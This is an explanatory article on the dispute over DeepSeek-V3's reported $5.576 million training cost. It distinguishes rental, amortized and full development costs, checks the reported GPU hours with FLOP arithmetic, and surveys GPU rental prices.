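# What counts in the cost of a training run: the DeepSeek-V3 dispute

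## The $5.6 million figure and the three things training cost can mean

The training cost of an AI model is the money a developer spends to produce it, excluding the cost of running it for users. Developers and commentators differ on which expenses to include. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had cost $5.576 million to train. A month later American investors, officials and rival executives were disputing the figure, and some gave figures of a billion dollars or more. Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. The choice also matters legally, because some laws contain a cost trigger, a dollar amount of training cost above which the law's duties apply.

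### DeepSeek and its V3 model

DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to IBM's explainer *DeepSeek*, three computer scientists founded High-Flyer in 2016 to trade by algorithm. In 2019 the fund set up an AI subsidiary with a reported $28 million of computing equipment, and in 2021 it increased that investment fivefold. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and financed it with its own money. The two companies often share staff and computers, which complicates any costing because the price of shared chips has to be divided between trading and AI.

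DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. V3 is a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting one token (a word or fragment of a word) after another. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a "mixture of experts", reduces the computation per token and therefore the cost.

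DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that does the calculations in training. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 US export rules, giving it the computing power of the H100 but slower links between chips. In October 2023, the US government banned H800 sales to China too.

DeepSeek trained V3 in three stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Context extension then increased how much text it can handle at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Post-training turned it into an assistant by training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding better answers (reinforcement learning). In this stage DeepSeek also used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the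 teacher. The teacher came from DeepSeek's own R1 series of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

### The sum and its caveat

A GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour. DeepSeek counted the GPU hours of each stage and multiplied them by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
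| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training accounts for 96 percent of the total. Post-training comes to $10,000, a sum that leaves out whatever DeepSeek had spent on the teacher.

Only the middle column records something that happened. The dollar column is converted from it. DeepSeek did not claim to have paid anyone $5.576 million, and heise online's *DeepSeek* rightly called the rental costs hypothetical. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, in which case there was no rental bill.

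DeepSeek wrote, immediately after giving the total, that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. The total therefore covers the final run, which directly produced the released model's weights, but not earlier experiments or abandoned attempts.

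The caveat is clear, but DeepSeek could have placed it better than in the introduction. In the abstract, which many readers never get past, DeepSeek gave 2.788 million GPU hours for V3's "full training" without it. "Full" there means all three training stages, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean all the computing used to develop V3.

### From V3 in December to R1 in January

Specialists noticed the number on the day of release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought it was by far the most interesting detail in the report. He compared DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had used eleven times as many GPU hours to train on about the same amount of text, and concluded that a frontier-class model now cost less than $6 million to train.

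The wider public heard the number a month later, mostly in connection with a different model. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published no cost for R1, as Lawfare noted, but other outlets used V3's figure. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported for Fortune on 27 January that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, about 3 to 5 percent of what OpenAI's comparable o1 had reportedly cost. TechSpot attributed V3's training details to R1, including the 2,048 H800s and the $5.576 million.

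That same Monday, 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent to close at $118.58. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history and more than double the previous record, according to *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC story carried by NBC DFW. Fortune (2025) reported matching figures the next day, and Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) puts the share price drop at 16.86 percent and the loss in market value at $589 billion.

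It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the cost figure, since investors had already had a month to read it. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, noted that day that R1 had set off the panic even though DeepSeek had published the training cost with V3 over Christmas. He thought people were alarmed partly by the low cost, but also because China had caught up with the leading US labs and DeepSeek had managed it despite the American chip ban.

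The costs cited for American models were no better defined. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had mentioned models that cost $100 million and others, then in training, that cost closer to $1 billion. Neither had explained his math, as Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* pointed out, so readers could not tell whether the figures covered only a final training run or much more. News reports also blurred the cost of training a model with the cost of building or developing it. The CNBC story reported that V3 had taken less than $6 million "to build". Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* began with the cost of training V3, compared it with American models that "cost billions", and a few paragraphs later described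 it as a fraction of the "development cost".

In September 2025, DeepSeek released what CTV News described as its first estimate of R1's training cost, in material that accompanied a peer-reviewed paper in the journal Nature. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported the figure as $294,000, on top of what the company had spent on the base model. Adding V3's $5.576 million gives about $5.87 million. The claim that R1 cost "under $6 million" therefore turned out to be roughly right as a sum of final runs, though nobody outside the company could have known that in January.

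### Three costs under one name

Suppose a company already has DeepSeek's code, data and settings, and wants to train the same model again on hired machines. It would pay the *final-run rental cost*:

final-run rental cost = GPU hours of the final run × market price of renting one GPU for one hour

The $5.576 million figure for V3 is based on a market rent for GPUs. Lawfare called it a marginal cost, as opposed to the cost of buying the chips, building a data center and hiring technical staff. The label fits only loosely, because companies that rent out GPUs have to recover what they paid for them, so the rent includes part of the purchase price. For an owner who repeats the run on idle machines, the marginal cost is little more than electricity and upkeep.

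A company that wants to enter the business with its own machines has to buy them first. This purchase is capital expenditure, which is money spent on lasting equipment, here mostly servers. Because the cluster will be used for years and for many jobs, it makes little sense to charge all of it to one model. The *amortized cluster cost* is the part of an owned cluster's purchase and running costs that is charged to one run. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million and lasts four years. A run that occupies all of it for two months uses one twenty-fourth of its life, so the run is charged about $4.2 million of the purchase price, plus two months of power and maintenance. That total is what the model cost the cluster's owner, but a newcomer would need the full $100 million before training could start.

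Unlike the two companies in these examples, a developer without the recipe has to invent it, and so faces the *full development cost*, which is all the spending needed to arrive at the model, including experiments, failed runs, staff and data as well as the final run. One example is the development of multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Patel and colleagues write that it took a whole team months of work, as well as GPU hours. DeepSeek had introduced the technique with V2, V3's predecessor, and the V3 cost table has no line for it.

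R1 and V2 use the same technique. The cost of developing it is a joint cost, so accountants need a rule for dividing it among the models that benefit. Charging all of it to V2 is defensible, and so is splitting it among the three models. Two careful accountants with complete access to DeepSeek's books could therefore report different full development costs for V3 without either making a mistake. The rental cost of the final run leaves much less room for disagreement, because once the run's boundaries are clear, only the hourly price is open to dispute.

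The three costs also cannot be added together. Rent and amortization are alternative prices for the same hours of the same chips, so adding a cluster's purchase price to the rental figure counts the hardware twice. A full development cost can use either method to price its computing, but not both.

### Who was pricing what

DeepSeek gave the rental cost of the final run and stated the figure's limits, as several people pointed out in its defense. On the day of the market fall, Thompson reprinted the whole passage, including the caveat, and concluded that nobody could replicate "DeepSeek the company" for $5.576 million. He found the number plausible as a price for the final run and put the burden of proof on the doubters. CNBC's later coverage, which NBC New York carried, also credited DeepSeek with "a clear caveat".

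Critics also cited the same sentence. Gavin Baker, an investment manager whom McKenna quoted, used it to argue that a $6 million price tag for R1 was wildly misleading. In his view, a $6 million run can produce a model of that quality only if the lab has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and has access to much larger clusters. Thompson's and Baker's conclusions are compatible, because the cost of repeating a training run is separate from the cost of reaching the point where a lab can do it.

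On 31 January Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline wrong. They compared it to picking one item from a product's bill of materials and presenting it as the cost of the whole product. They said it left out research and development, which belongs to full development cost, and the total cost of owning the hardware, which belongs to amortized cluster cost. Their best-known number, about $1.6 billion, is an estimate for all of DeepSeek's servers rather than for either of these costs. They say the same servers are also used for High-Flyer's trading and for answering users' queries. TechSpot, which had already attributed V3's cost to R1, nonetheless presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind the $5.576 million. This compared equipment used by two companies with the cost of one model.

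David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar, posted about the SemiAnalysis report on X the same day. He wrote that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its cluster, and that the $6 million figure was "highly misleading" because it left out capital expenditure and R&D and described at best the final training run. DeepSeek had itself described the figure as covering the final run. His point about R&D is fair to anyone who had taken the figure for the full cost of development. His point about capital expenditure is weaker, because $2 an hour is a price for using the hardware, and a critic would have to show that it is too low. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint on 10 February, calling the claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" and saying that DeepSeek "seems to have only reported" its final training round (Fortune, 2025), a limit DeepSeek had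 already stated.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open language models at the institute Ai2, had raised the objection before the panic. Within weeks of V3's release, he wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the GPU hours were a useful measure of how efficiently DeepSeek trains. But he called it "deceptive" to price those hours at market rates and present the result as the cost of the model. He wanted the cost to include the experiments, the staff and the ownership of the chips, though he granted that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented them. His own estimate was of the company's yearly spending, which is a broader measure than V3's full development cost because it also covers other models.

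Lambert later added a note to the post after a commentator, Teortaxes, pointed out to him that DeepSeek itself had said the costs were not the full picture. Lambert explained that he had mostly been objecting to how the public received the numbers. With that note, the charge of deception applies to people who repeat $5.576 million as the cost of developing V3, and hardly to DeepSeek. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, went much further and told Fox Business that DeepSeek had released the number specifically to harm US companies, citing the fall in share prices as evidence. But DeepSeek published the number in a table in a technical paper, with a disclaimer, the day after Christmas, which would have been an odd way to pursue that goal.

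In a newsletter issue on R1, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI computing, considered only the final run and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting. It first estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit for counting training computation, the run needed. It then checked what share of the chips' maximum arithmetic rate (utilization of peak, or MFU) the reported GPU hours implied, and judged the hours, if anything, high for such a model. Epoch AI also complained that the public discussion kept confusing V3's pre-training with R1's reinforcement learning. It estimated the cost of the latter at around $1 million, warning that this could be wrong in either direction, and the estimate was more than three times the sum DeepSeek later disclosed. Epoch AI stated that all its figures leave out experiments, personnel and overhead.

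Amodei separated the costs more carefully than anyone else in the dispute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, he accepted $6 million as the cost of training one specific model and distinguished it from a company's overall R&D spending, which is much higher. He rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, writing that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of the US labs. His distinction between training cost and overall R&D does not depend on the Sonnet figure, but his comparison of the two models does. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, and he gave no breakdown of the Sonnet figure, so readers have only his word that it covers the same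 items as DeepSeek's.

A few critics disputed the facts rather than the accounting. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which export controls barred it from buying. Even if true, this would not change the rental cost of V3's final run, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a given model on 2,048 of them. Amodei said that both DeepSeek and the US labs have many more chips than they use for their headline models. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, doubted that H800s could have produced such a model. If Mortonson was right, the cost estimate would change, because both the hours and the hourly price would be different with other chips. Amodei raised a smaller doubt about the facts in a footnote, saying that outsiders can verify the model's size but depend on DeepSeek for the number of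 training tokens.

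## Counting the GPU hours of the final run

The most direct way to count GPU hours is to multiply the number of GPUs by the hours they ran. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs running around the clock uses 49,152 GPU hours a day. At that rate, V3's 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training took about 54 days, and all three training stages took about 57. This is consistent with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which states that pre-training took less than two months.

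Even the GPU hours look partly calculated. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2,664,000 GPU hours, the total reported for pre-training. DeepSeek most likely calculated that total from a measured training speed and the number of tokens. If it measured the speed while everything was working, the total leaves out hours lost to breakdowns, which cluster logs would include.

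A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. It compares two ways of wiring the cluster and reports a training speed of about 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens without a pause takes 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU hours, which is almost exactly the published figure. Either the cluster lost very little time in two months or the published figure excludes lost time.

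### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

Outsiders have no access to DeepSeek's logs, but they can estimate how much arithmetic the training needed and ask whether the chips could have done it in the time. The usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, takes 2 because the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which computes how to correct the model, takes 4, with 2 to trace the error back to the previous layer and 2 to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Epoch AI uses the same split.

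Only active parameters count because the model doesn't use the others to process a given token. Most of V3's layers each contain 256 blocks of parameters called routed experts, and the model sends each token to just 8 of them, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6,200 trillion operations per second for each GPU, more than three times the maximum rate of an H800, and would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had made up its hours.

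With 37 billion active parameters, the check has three steps:

1. 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole of pre-training.
2. Dividing by 2.664 million GPU hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour.
3. Dividing by 3,600 seconds gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per GPU, or 343 trillion.

The hours in step 2 have to be those of pre-training alone, because the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to that stage.

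### How fast the chips could have gone

Whether 343 trillion operations per second is believable depends on the chip's peak rate, which varies with the chip's version and the number format. Epoch AI assumed DeepSeek used the version of the H800 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. It put that chip's peak at 1,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for most of V3's multiplications. The training run would then have used about 23 percent of the chip's peak rate.

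DeepSeek seems to have had a faster version. Zhao and colleagues identify the company's chips as H800 SXMs, which sit on a special server board instead of in a slot. They report that 385 trillion operations per second is 38.94 percent of the peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which puts that peak at about 989 trillion. 8-bit arithmetic is in theory twice as fast, so its peak is about 1,980 trillion. Using that peak lowers V3's utilization from 23 to 17 percent.

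DeepSeek's own 39 percent is higher, partly because it refers to the 16-bit peak and partly because it includes more work. The formula with the factor 6 covers multiplication by parameters but leaves out the comparisons in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3, whereas Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion with attention. Some software also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses, and that convention raises the total to about 280 billion. The same training run can therefore have any of these utilizations:

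| FLOP counted per token | Peak rate per GPU | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 222 billion (parameters only) | 1,980 trillion (SXM, 8-bit) | 17% |
| 222 billion | 1,500 trillion (PCIe, 8-bit, as Epoch AI assumed) | 23% |
| 222 billion | 989 trillion (SXM, 16-bit) | 35% |
| 250 billion (with attention) | 989 trillion (SXM, 16-bit) | 39% |
| 280 billion (with unused comparisons too) | 989 trillion (SXM, 16-bit) | 44% |

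The gap between one lab's 23 percent and another's 40 percent may reflect a difference in number formats rather than engineering. It is safer to compare operations per second per GPU, using the same formula for both models.

The choice hardly matters for judging whether DeepSeek understated its hours. Pre-training would have taken about 460,000 GPU hours even if every chip had run at 100 percent of the highest peak in the table, which no real training run achieves. DeepSeek reported almost six times as many. V3's calculated utilization is therefore not implausibly high, as it would be if DeepSeek had reported too few hours for the work.

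### Why the hours look high

Epoch AI thought the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive, and attributed the expense to the amount of data the GPUs had to exchange. V3's experts sit on different GPUs, so the data for each token has to travel to 8 experts in each of 58 layers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens this comes to about 10²⁰ bytes, which would take more than 11 days to send over InfiniBand, the network between the servers. That covers only sending data to the experts in the forward pass. With sending the results back and the backward pass included, communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

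DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by sending data while the GPUs were calculating, and by never sending a token to experts on more than four servers. But according to Zhao and colleagues, up to 20 of each GPU's processing units handled communication during training and were not available for the model's arithmetic.

Another outside estimate comes from *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), a general treatment of what language models cost. It puts V3 at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours, slightly below the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate takes the model's size from DeepSeek and implies a speed of about 320 trillion operations per second per GPU. At that speed, a FLOP count close to DeepSeek's also gives GPU hours close to DeepSeek's.

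Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, is more informative. Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours on about 15 trillion tokens, and Willison noticed that this was eleven times V3's total. Meta also had better chips, the H100s that US export rules kept from DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses this contrast to argue that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. The three-step check shows that V3 took fewer GPU hours because it needed less computation. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so its training needed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its GPUs each averaged about 328 trillion FLOP per second, close to the 343 trillion that V3's averaged.

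The two companies' chips therefore worked at nearly the same speed, and V3 needed fewer hours because it used one-eleventh as many parameters per token. Including the computation for attention widens V3's lead in speed to only about 17 percent. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first open large model to use 8-bit arithmetic in training. This seems to have roughly made up for the slower links and the extra traffic between experts.

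### What a plausible count can still hide

The check compares the reported hours with the reported work, so it cannot show whether a developer has understated both by the same factor. If DeepSeek had trained on 29.6 trillion tokens over 5.3 million GPU hours and published half of each figure, the speed per GPU would be the same and the figures would pass. Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own report for the number of tokens, but anyone can confirm V3's size from the published files. Epoch AI did so by multiplying out the dimensions of the routed experts, which gave 653 billion parameters.

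The model's quality is an indirect hint of how much text it was trained on, since more training text usually makes a better model. Some people doubted the figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP because V3 outperforms models that took more computing to train. Epoch AI replied that Llama 3 70B, which took about twice V3's computing and scores well below it, lacks many of V3's design improvements, and that DeepSeek may also have had better data. That answer is reasonable, but unlike the arithmetic on the GPU hours, it depends on a judgment about how much good design improves a model.

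The calculation cannot reveal work done outside the final run. If DeepSeek had trained V3 in full, discarded the model and trained it again, it would have used twice the GPU hours, but the check on the successful run would look the same. The company's account makes this unlikely. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each technique on small models, making a few adjustments at large scale and then combining everything in a single full run, though an outsider cannot confirm this from the GPU hours.

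The run also doesn't reveal how many other chips DeepSeek owned. Zhao and colleagues write that the network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the installation to just over two thousand. That limit applied to the network on which DeepSeek trained V3, and the company could have had other clusters.

### Where the final run begins and ends

Even with complete logs, two people can arrive at different counts because they have to decide which hours belong to the run. Hours lost to hardware failures are the easiest to decide. Zhao and colleagues list crashed servers, broken GPUs and memory errors among the causes of restarts, and the risk grows with the size of the cluster. After a failure, the engineers load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps that followed it. The repeated steps add GPU hours but no new tokens. They belong in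 the count because anyone who repeats the run must expect some failures. For V3, every 1 percent of extra time adds about 27,000 GPU hours.

Rollbacks are a harder case. Sometimes the model's error suddenly jumps, and the engineers return to an earlier copy of the model and discard the steps in between. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3, but it was describing the stability of the training, so the statement may not cover restarts after hardware failures. V4, its successor, was less stable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that when the error jumped, the training system rolled back a short way and switched for a while to a safer procedure that took about 20 percent longer. DeepSeek says the extra time was negligible over the whole run.

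A strict reading of the definition of a final run excludes discarded steps, because they did not produce the released weights. That seems too strict for a short automatic rollback, since the developer could not have finished the run without it. Going back several weeks and continuing with new settings is closer to abandoning an attempt. No natural line separates the two cases, so a developer would do best to publish both the GPU hours of the whole job and the GPU hours on the path that led to the released weights.

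A count of "pre-training hours" would exclude context extension for V3 but include it for V4. In V3, it was a separate stage that took 119,000 GPU hours, about 4 percent of the total. DeepSeek made it part of V4's pre-training, gradually lengthening the texts from 4,000 tokens to a million. The factor-6 formula also becomes less accurate for long texts, because it ignores the computation for attention, which usually makes up a larger share of the total as texts get longer.

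Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, or 0.2 percent of V3's total. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of that model's pre-training cost. Ten percent of V3's pre-training would be 266,000 GPU hours, more than fifty times what DeepSeek reported for V3's post-training. Counting only pre-training makes little difference for V3, but for a recent model it may leave out a substantial part of the final run.

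The FLOP formula also needs adjusting for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. For V3's architecture and answers of about 4,000 tokens, Epoch AI counts 8 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6, because attention roughly doubles the compute needed to generate each token.

Finally, the count excludes chips that a developer reserves but does not use, because a GPU hour means an hour of a chip in use. Suppose DeepSeek had done V3's post-training on 64 GPUs, which would have taken a little over three days. If the other 1,984 had stood idle, the company would have reserved 160,000 GPU hours to use 5,000. A company that had rented the whole cluster would still have to pay for the idle time, but an owner can give the free chips other work. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a scheduler on DeepSeek's cluster that can interrupt any job to make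 room for a more urgent one. On such a system, little idle time can be attributed to any one model.

Short waits during training are different, because the GPUs cannot do other work in that time. Zhao and colleagues measured training steps of about 20 seconds, in which GPUs spent about 2 seconds waiting for work from other GPUs. V3's published GPU hours include this waiting time.

### What DeepSeek disclosed after V3

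Unlike the V3 report, the V3.2 and V4 reports do not state total GPU hours in the abstract or introduction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reuses the $2 rental price to estimate the cost of running the model for users.

According to V3.2's report, DeepSeek started from a saved copy of an earlier model, V3.1-Terminus, and continued pre-training it on another 946 billion tokens. At V3's speed, that would take about 170,000 GPU hours, not counting post-training or the hours already spent on the earlier model. The estimate is rough because V3.2 trained on much longer texts and used a new form of attention that needs less compute.

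DeepSeek published parameter and training-token counts for two V4 models. The larger, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion and trained on 32 trillion tokens, for about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of V3's total. If each chip had run at V3's 343 trillion operations per second, V4-Pro would have needed about 7.9 million GPU hours and V4-Flash about 2.0 million. At twice that speed, each would have needed half as many hours. DeepSeek published the GPU hours for V3, so an outsider could calculate the speed and judge whether it was believable, but estimating hours from parameters and tokens requires assuming the speed.

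## Pricing GPU hours at rental rates

The rental cost of the final run depends on the number of GPU hours and the hourly price. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour, without giving a source, so V3's 2.788 million GPU hours came to $5.6 million. Every 10-cent change in the hourly price changes the total by about $279,000. In late 2024, published prices for similar chips ranged from about $1.90 to $7 an hour.

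### What an hour's rent pays for

The rent has to cover servers, power, data-center space and capital, the four items that SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* uses to calculate the cost of a GPU hour. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put an eight-GPU H100 server at about $190,000, or $250,000 with its share of the network, storage and other equipment. That is $31,250 per GPU, or 89 cents an hour over four years of uninterrupted use. An H100 draws 700 watts, and even if the rest of the server and the cooling double that, electricity adds only 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

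Patel and Nishball assume a full cost of $1.42 per GPU hour before any rental margin. On the assumptions above, that leaves 39 cents for the building, upkeep and the cost of capital. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found similar proportions in the hardware and energy costs of large training runs. On average, chips made up 44 percent of those costs, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy about a tenth.

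The provider also has to cover the cost of hours when nobody rents the machine. If customers use its GPUs 80 percent of the time, it needs about $1.78 per rented hour to recover a cost of $1.42 for every hour, so a rent of $2 leaves a margin of 22 cents. At 60 percent, it would need $2.37 and would lose money at $2.

DeepSeek could apply a rental price to machines it did not rent because the price measures what their use was worth. National statisticians likewise value owner-occupied houses at the rent they would fetch. While V3 was training, DeepSeek could not use the cluster for other work or rent it to someone else. The argument is weaker if the chips would otherwise have been idle. A rental price is at least realistic for V3's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. According to Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, that was among the most common sizes that "neoclouds", companies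 specializing in GPU rental, were building at the time.

### A year's contract or on demand

GPU rental prices depend heavily on the length of the commitment. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for the H100, the widely rented GPU most similar to DeepSeek's H800. The ranges below cover the middle half of prices. The composite index blends contract surveys with cloud prices and gives extra weight to the biggest clouds, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, which charge more. The last column keeps V3's GPU hours unchanged and prices them at the midpoint of the one-year range.

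| Period | One-year contract | On demand | Composite index | V3 at one-year midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 | $5.6 million |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 | $5.4 million |
| Oct 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 | $4.7 million |
| Jan 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 | $4.9 million |
| Mar 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out | $2.80 | $6.6 million |
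| Apr 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out | no value | $6.7 million |

DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU hour is the midpoint of the range for one-year rentals in the quarter when it released V3. The same hours would have cost $7.9 to $8.8 million at on-demand prices and $10.9 million at the composite index.

The one-year price requires paying for the full year. A year's contract for 2,048 GPUs covers 17.9 million GPU hours and costs $35.9 million at $2 per hour, and V3 would have used less than a sixth of those hours. The typical 25 percent prepayment would have been about $9 million, more than DeepSeek's figure for the whole run. So $2 is a fair price for a lab that has work for the cluster during the other ten months, as DeepSeek presumably had. A customer who wanted only to repeat V3 and then return the machines would have paid closer to $3 per hour, provided it could find 2,048 connected GPUs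 free for two months.

### The fall and the rise

In March 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) described a buyers' market for H100-class chips, and one-year prices kept falling until the autumn. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected it to keep falling as newer chips arrived. It attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. More expensive memory also drove up server prices, and some operators delayed new clusters. measuredai's *Neoclouds* gives a price of about $2.65 for May 2026. At that rate, V3 would cost $7.4 million.

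The composite index doesn't show this rise, and it fell slightly between October and March. One likely reason is that posted prices lag. According to SemiAnalysis, providers tend to leave on-demand prices alone for long periods and change them only when too many machines are idle or all of them are rented. By March 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out, so a posted price no longer meant that GPUs were available at that price. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left.

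Only posted prices are available for late 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon's prepaid blocks are listed at $5.97. V3's GPU hours would cost $4.2 million at the lowest price and $19.5 million at the highest.

### Posted prices and paid prices

Most GPU rental happens under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis estimates those prices by surveying more than a hundred providers and customers, and checks the answers against actual deals. That makes its one-year series better evidence than any price list, but outsiders have to trust it, because the company sells the underlying data and helps AI labs find clusters to rent.

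In Hong Kong, one of the few places with public prices for the H800 itself, approved users pay far less than the list price. Cyberport's *AISS Technical Specifications* (2024), from a government-backed computing center, lists an eight-GPU H800 server at HK$320,000 a month, or about $7 per GPU hour. At that rate, V3's GPU hours would cost $19.6 million. But the government subsidizes approved users by an average of 70 percent of the list price, according to *Supercomputing sparks AI innovation* (2026), a Hong Kong government news report. These users therefore paid about $2.10 per GPU hour on average, and at that rate V3's hours would cost $5.9 million.

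A negotiated discount reduces what the provider receives, but under this subsidy taxpayers cover the rest of the price, so the full cost of the computing includes their share. Still, $7 is not a market price, since few users would have paid it without the subsidy.

### One GPU or a connected cluster

The rental price must also be for machines that could have trained V3. *AI Subsidy Scheme provided by Cyberport and Science Park*, a guide from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, lists single H800s at the city's Science Park for HK$14,400 a month, or about US$2.50 an hour. At that rate, training V3 would cost US$7.1 million. But Science Park rents out at most eight GPUs at a time, and V3 needed 2,048 that could exchange data constantly.

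Cyberport's price includes a fast InfiniBand network and storage, but these add too little to make it almost three times as high. The network accounts for about a sixth of hardware and energy costs in the averages from Cottier and colleagues. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* reports a Chinese offer of a server with cheaper chips at a basic rent of 11,500 yuan a month, plus 1,000 yuan, or about 9 percent, for a fast network. Most of the gap in Hong Kong must come from something else, perhaps a list price set with the subsidy in mind.

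Cyberport could not have hosted V3's training run either. Cyberport's *AISS Guide and Conditions for Applicants* (2024) limits each application to ten servers, or 80 GPUs, for twelve months. Those GPUs would have needed four years to supply V3's GPU hours.

Two clusters of networked GPUs can also differ in speed, even with the same chips. In their 2025 report, Patel and Nishball write that one of Google's older H100 services ran mixture-of-experts models, the type V3 belongs to, with utilization 15 to 20 percent below average. They conclude that customers should pay 10 to 20 percent less for it. Anyone who prices V3's hours at that service's rate should therefore also increase the number of hours.

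### Chinese or American prices

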